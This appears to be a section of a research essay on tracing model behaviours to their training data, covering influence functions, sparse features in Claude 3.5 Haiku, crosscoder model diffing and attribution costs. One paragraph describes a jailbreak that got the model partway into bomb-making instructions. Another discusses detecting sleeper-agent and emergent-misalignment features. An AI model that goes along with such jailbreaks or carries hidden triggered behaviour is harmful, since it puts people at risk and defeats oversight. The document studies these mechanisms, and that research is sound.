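A behaviour that appears after fine-tuning may depend on something the model learned in pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to models trained in both stages. It tested EK-FAC on only a single stage, using a model with about 1.6 million weights. The estimates scored 0.612 for accuracy when they included the attention blocks and 0.523 when they covered only the MLP blocks. Grosse and colleagues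 left out attention, which probably made their estimates less accurate, but such a small model is a poor guide to how much.

RL is harder to analyse in this way because the model writes its own training text and the reward determines what it learns from that text, so a score for the text alone would leave out part of the cause. OpenAI looked at the rewards directly in its goblin investigation.

### What a feature is

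A feature is a pattern in a network's activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or smallness. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training a replacement for the MLP neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The replacement has 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers labelled units by looking at the texts that activated them.

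They then traced how features affect one another. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

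Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar analysis of how a model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, and the model then answered in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

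This agrees with the growth in cross-language influence that Grosse and colleagues found by a different method. But a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend, and the models may have differed in ways other than size.

### Why shared features can help or harm

When training changes what a shared feature does, the change can affect every domain that uses the feature. Suppose a feature for playful language is strongly active in casual chat and weakly active in legal writing. Training on chat then strengthens its connection to the word "goblin", so that the word's log-probability rises by an amount equal to the feature's activity:

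| Setting | Feature activity | "Goblin" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 0.8 | 2.2 times as likely |
| Coding help | 0.4 | 1.5 times as likely |
| Legal writing | 0.1 | 1.1 times as likely |

The same process could also spread improvements. If training in English improved how a model uses a feature for fractions, its answers about fractions in French might improve too. Sharing more features could therefore increase both useful transfer and spillover.

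A feature that is useful in almost every context can also interfere with refusals of harmful requests. Anthropic studied a jailbreak that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to start giving bomb-making instructions. Features that promote correct grammar and consistency helped keep the answer going, and the model refused only after it had finished a sentence.

These studies did not train a behaviour in one language and measure it in another, so they do not show that shared features cause spillover. Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiments provide some indirect evidence that they do, since habits spread more easily between system prompts that produced similar internal activity. A better test would be to train several behaviours, each in a single domain, and check whether those with more widely shared features spread further.

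### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing looks for features that differ between two models, such as the same model before and after fine-tuning. One tool is the crosscoder, which learns a single set of features from the activity of both models. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), model diffing has revealed mechanisms behind emergent misalignment and "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour appears only after a trigger.

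Narrow fine-tuning may change so little that a crosscoder mainly represents what the original and fine-tuned models have in common. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version that reserves some features for the differences. The researchers tested it on ten models, including some with emergent misalignment, and found a feature related to the new behaviour in every one. Three other crosscoders each found one in four to six of the models. A feature counted only if the behaviour matched the texts that activated it most and changing its activity had the expected effect.

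The result is promising, but the researchers already knew which behaviours to look for, and the fine-tuning was narrow. Ordinary training changes many things at once, so someone comparing two versions of ChatGPT would still have to work out which new internal features mattered.

Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports a feature found only in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one found only in Llama that controls narratives of American exceptionalism. Because these models have different developers and training data, the comparison can't show which domain produced either feature.

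Influence functions could help trace a feature to its source in the training data. Most studies use the loss on a piece of text as the output f, but *Concept Influence* (2026) uses a concept inside the model. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the usual approach tends to find documents related to general ideas in the text, while the concept-based approach more directly finds documents related to the trait itself.

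### Features that accompany a behaviour without causing it

A feature may be active whenever a behaviour occurs without helping to cause it. For example, mentions of goblins might always activate a feature for fantasy fiction, even if a feature for playful language caused them. Suppressing each feature in turn would show which one caused the mentions. Nadaf ran this kind of test by removing the persona subspace.

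Intervening on a feature can change a model's behaviour without showing how training affected that behaviour. For example, strengthening a feature for French might make any model answer in French. If a model began slipping into French after a new round of training, that experiment wouldn't show whether the training had changed this feature or something else.

Feature analysis also misses much of what happens in a network. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from these successes. The replacement units reproduce the original model imperfectly, and the method does not explain how the attention layers work. A person needs a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words, so checking thousands of conversations this way would be impractical.

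### The cost compared with an ablation

For small models, attribution takes much less computation than retraining. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs to train 275 models, or about 21 hours per model. Calculating the influence scores for 15 phenomena in five models took 190 hours on L40S GPUs, or about two and a half hours for each phenomenon in each model. The hours aren't directly comparable because the two types of GPU differ in speed, but the gap is large.

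For a large model, scoring every document for attribution can cost about as much as ablating one domain, which gives a more direct answer. Attribution saves money when a sample of documents is enough or when researchers can use the same gradients to study many behaviours.

Tracing a behaviour to its training data may be most useful for choosing which ablations to run. Developers of a model with 24 datasets, like Gato, could score a sample from each dataset for its influence on a behaviour, then retrain once without each of the two that seemed most responsible. This would take two new training runs instead of 24, but it could still miss the source of a behaviour that either of two datasets can produce alone.
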